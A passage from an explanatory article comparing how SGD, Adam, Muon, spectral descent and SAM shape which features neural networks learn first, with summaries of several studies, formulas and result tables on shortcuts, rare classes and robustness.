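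Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and targets then split into separate components, like the gradient above, and the network has to learn each component's strength s. If σ is the strength it has learned so far, gradient flow on the squared error gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor s − σ is the remaining error. The factor σ appears because a component that is almost absent from one layer passes almost no gradient to the other. Growth is therefore slow at first, then exponential at a rate of 2s, and finally levels off. Learning the component takes time proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting weights.

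Spectral descent removes both factors from the speed. Each layer's share of a component grows at a constant rate until the component is complete, so the product grows as

σ(t) = min(t², s)

The time needed is now proportional to √s. All components grow together, and the weakest finishes first because it has the least to learn.

Take two components with s = 4 and s = 1. In the table, gradient flow starts with both strengths at 0.001, and spectral descent starts from zero:

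| Time | Gradient flow, s = 4 | Gradient flow, s = 1 | Spectral descent, s = 4 | Spectral descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

Although the two methods use different time units, we can compare the order in which they learn the components. At time 2, gradient flow has learned all of the strong component but only 5% of the weak one. The loss barely falls at this point because the network is close to a saddle. Spectral descent finishes learning the weak component at time 1, when it has learned a quarter of the strong one.

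This is pure stepwise learning, though in this model both methods eventually learn both components. Spectral descent has a practical drawback even here. After learning a component, it still takes full-sized steps on the tiny remaining error, so the component's strength oscillates around the correct value.

In the pixel experiment, Dragutinović and Ranganath take the digit to be the strong component when the pixel is faint. This is an analogy to the theory, because the network was convolutional and nonlinear. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, whereas the digit and the pixel always occurred together. Once a network learns one of two such redundant features, little error remains to drive learning of the other, so the order of learning can affect the final network. This fits SGD's stable preference for the digit.

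The theory covers Muon's simplified form but does not generally extend to Adam. Adam rescales every weight separately, so it can mix the components during training, and one equation per component is then not enough to track their strengths. The exception is when the weight matrices are diagonal, so that every component has its own weights. In that case, signGD and spectral descent follow exactly the same path. Otherwise, only experiments support the claim that Adam also loses SGD's stepwise bias.

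### Finding a rule that several tasks share

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a common rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with a routing task. A linear network has seven inputs, each with its own encoder, and seven outputs, each with its own decoder, but all the data pass through one shared 64-by-64 matrix. Each input has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must map each number to the same target vector whichever input and output are in use.

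Each input was paired with only two of the outputs during training, so the network was trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairs. It could memorize these or learn to translate all seven codes into a common one. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the correct answers for the 35 unseen pairs, while the one trained with spectral descent did poorly on them. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4 with SGD, as many directions as the task needs. With spectral descent its effective rank was much higher, which by this measure makes the representation richer.

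An earlier analysis by Andrew Saxe, Shagun Sodhani and Sam Lewallen (2022) explains SGD's success. A shared solution, which works for many input-output pairs, receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a solution that works for only one pair. Early growth is exponential, so the shared solution becomes much larger than the other. Spectral descent makes both grow at the same speed, so the shared solution loses its advantage and the outcome depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

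The second test used full Muon and a small transformer with two layers of two attention heads each. The transformer had to predict the next number in sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2. The researchers trained it on skips of 1, −1, 2, 3 and −3 and tested it on −2. The transformer trained with SGD learned the unseen skip, but the one trained with Muon did not. Adam and AdamW seemed to fail too.

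The researchers trace this to the number of heads in use. For a simplified form of attention, they prove that gradient flow learns the heads one after another, while spectral descent learns them simultaneously. In a simulation with 20 heads and only two directions to learn, gradient descent used only as many heads as it needed, while Muon used all 20. When all the heads are in use, different heads may learn different skips in the cycle task, even though one rule would cover every skip. Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. AdamW did better on the unseen skip when the researchers switched on its weights head by head, though the result varied greatly with the learning rate.

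However, SGD's success seemed to disappear when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added the feedforward layers that normally sit between attention layers. Lowering the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4 also eliminated it. The experiment shows that stepwise learning can help a transformer find a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect this in a typical language model, which uses cross-entropy, layer normalization and feedforward layers.

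### When the weaker features are useful

Muon does better when the useful signal is weak. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. They decomposed the images and found that the strongest components represented colour, while weaker ones represented the digit's shape.

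They compared Muon with Signum and with a version of SGD with momentum that gives every step the same length. All three were almost perfect on images with the usual colours. On images with the opposite colours, Muon improved early in training, and the other two took much longer. Signum, the closest of the three to Adam, takes the sign of each entry, but this did not give the network Muon's balanced learning. In the coloured-patch experiment, Adam did much better than SGD, but there the shortcut occupied only a few pixels.

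Muon also helped with rare classes. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes were 20 times as common as others. The optimizers had similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training.

Their theory uses a linear model with a single layer and squared error. Each class has its own direction μ units from the origin, with noise of variance σ² around it. If a class makes up a share p of the data, its weight settles at

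μp / (μ²p + σ²)

Gradient descent approaches each class's final weight exponentially, at a rate proportional to μ²p + σ², where p is the class's share of the data. Spectral descent approaches it at constant speed. In one of the paper's examples, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, with μ = 1, σ² = 0.125 and a learning rate of 0.01. The formulas imply that gradient descent needs about 370 steps to bring the most common class to 90% of its final weight and about 710 for the rarest. With spectral descent, these classes reach their full final weights in about 80 and 62 steps, respectively. Adding layers speeds up spectral descent and brings the finishing times closer together.

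Both methods end at the same solution, so spectral descent has better worst-class performance only if training stops early. The gap remains even if gradient descent takes steps of constant length. Kunstner and colleagues gave a similar account of Adam and rare words.

### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in Muon's favour in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained ResNet-18 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. They gave the optimizers equal training budgets and tuned each one's learning rate separately. They left SGD out of the text experiments because it did not train GPT-2 effectively.

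They then corrupted the test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and bad weather, at five levels of severity. They added typing errors to the test text, including missing letters and letters from neighbouring keys. To test how well the image features transfer, they froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on four new tasks, which covered satellite images, flowers, food and cars. The table averages these four results.

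| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on new tasks | 75.2% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on new tasks | 72.4% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2, perplexity with typing errors | – | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity with typing errors | – | 33.64 | 31.92 |

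Muon is best in every row (for perplexity, lower is better), but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is tiny. The 0.32-point difference on corrupted images is about twice its standard error, which is not significant with three runs each. SGD is slightly ahead of Muon on blur and on digital artefacts such as compression. On ViT-S, Muon's lead over Adam is small but clear. SGD beats Adam on the convolutional network but loses to it on the transformer, so the architecture again affects the comparison.

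After fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, the GPT-2 models pretrained with Muon also had lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam, even though Ruan and colleagues used Adam for all the fine-tuning. However, Muon trains faster, so it can reach a lower training loss than Adam on the same budget. Some of its advantage on corrupted and new data may therefore come from having learned the original task better.

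At the last layer of ViT-S, the correct class's output score exceeded the highest score among the other classes by an average of 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. The effective rank of the hidden features, averaged over the layers, was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. By this measure Adam's features were less varied than SGD's, yet they were more robust and transferred better on average. Effective rank is therefore a poor guide to feature quality across optimizers, and Adam does not always learn richer features than SGD.

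A theorem in the paper also separates Adam from Muon. It concerns a linear classifier whose classes form groups of n, as dog breeds do. Every input has a feature of strength a that is common to its group and one of strength b, at least as large, that is unique to its class. The researchers measure how much more strongly the classifier separates groups than it separates classes within a group:

- Muon: √(1 + a²n/b²)
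- Adam, simplified to signGD: 1 + an/b

With a = b and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. For gradient descent, the ratio changes during training, but the paper's equations give an initial value of 1 + a²n/b², which is also 101 here. If a is smaller than b, Adam's ratio starts higher than gradient descent's. According to the theorem, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss throughout training. The same is true of Muon compared with gradient descent until the loss is extremely small.

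None of these tests has a planted or known spurious feature. Noise and typing errors weaken useful signals, so a network benefits when it can use several of them. This is compatible with Muon's failure on the faint pixel, where the additional feature was misleading.

### Balancing features by other means

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older modification of SGD, also stops strong features from crowding out weaker ones. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in a direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Its inventors wanted to find flat regions of the loss. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that it also makes the network learn strong and weak features more evenly.

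Consider a last layer that gives a weight of 1 to an easy feature and to a hard one. On some example, the easy feature supports the correct label with a value of 3 and the hard one with a value of 1. Moving uphill by ρ = 0.5 lowers the two weights to about 0.53 and 0.84, because the easy feature contributes more to the low loss. This has two effects on the gradient for the earlier layers:

- The hard feature now has about 1.6 times the weight of the easy one, so the network learns it relatively faster.
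- The network is less confident about the example, whose influence under logistic loss rises about 4.5-fold. Examples that the easy feature already handles can therefore still teach the network the hard one.

In a synthetic task with a straight-line feature and a spiral, Springer and colleagues found that each effect on its own improved the spiral feature, and that the two together accounted for the whole benefit. They then measured decoded error, the counterpart of decoded accuracy, on four image data sets:

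| Data set | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits stacked on CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digits combined with images of clothing | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM improved how well the networks represented the hard feature in every case, though the gain on Waterbirds is about as large as the variation between runs. The hard feature is the background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA, which are the spurious features in the usual versions of these tasks. Better balance therefore made the networks better at representing the shortcut as well as the core feature. This helps someone who later retrains the last layer, but doesn't guarantee that the original classifier relies less on the shortcut.

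### Which feature is stronger

The pixel and Colored MNIST experiments gave opposite results for SGD, but in both, learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is the one the network should use. Dragutinović and Ranganath point out that colour was the stronger feature in the earlier work, whereas the digit was probably stronger than their faint pixel.

A small calculation shows how the same bias can help or hurt when two features are redundant. Suppose a two-layer diagonal network sees one input that is always 4 times the label (+1 or −1) and another that equals the label. Both product weights start at 0.001, and training continues until the output is correct. The features then contribute to the output as follows:

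| | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| SignGD | 80% | 20% |

Gradient flow relies almost entirely on the stronger feature. When that is the core feature, the shortcut contributes almost nothing to the output, whereas under signGD it supplies a fifth. When the shortcut is stronger, signGD is the safer choice because it retains some use of the core feature, though it still relies mainly on the shortcut. The calculation gives each feature its own input, which helps signGD balance them, and the results with Signum on Colored MNIST suggest that this balance can be much weaker when features overlap.

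A feature's strength depends on both the data and the network. A feature is stronger if its pixels are brighter or it appears in more examples, and pretraining can make a complex feature easy to use. How simple a feature looks to a person is therefore an unreliable guide to which optimizer will do better. A more direct test would be to train the same network with SGD on each feature separately and see which lowers the loss faster.
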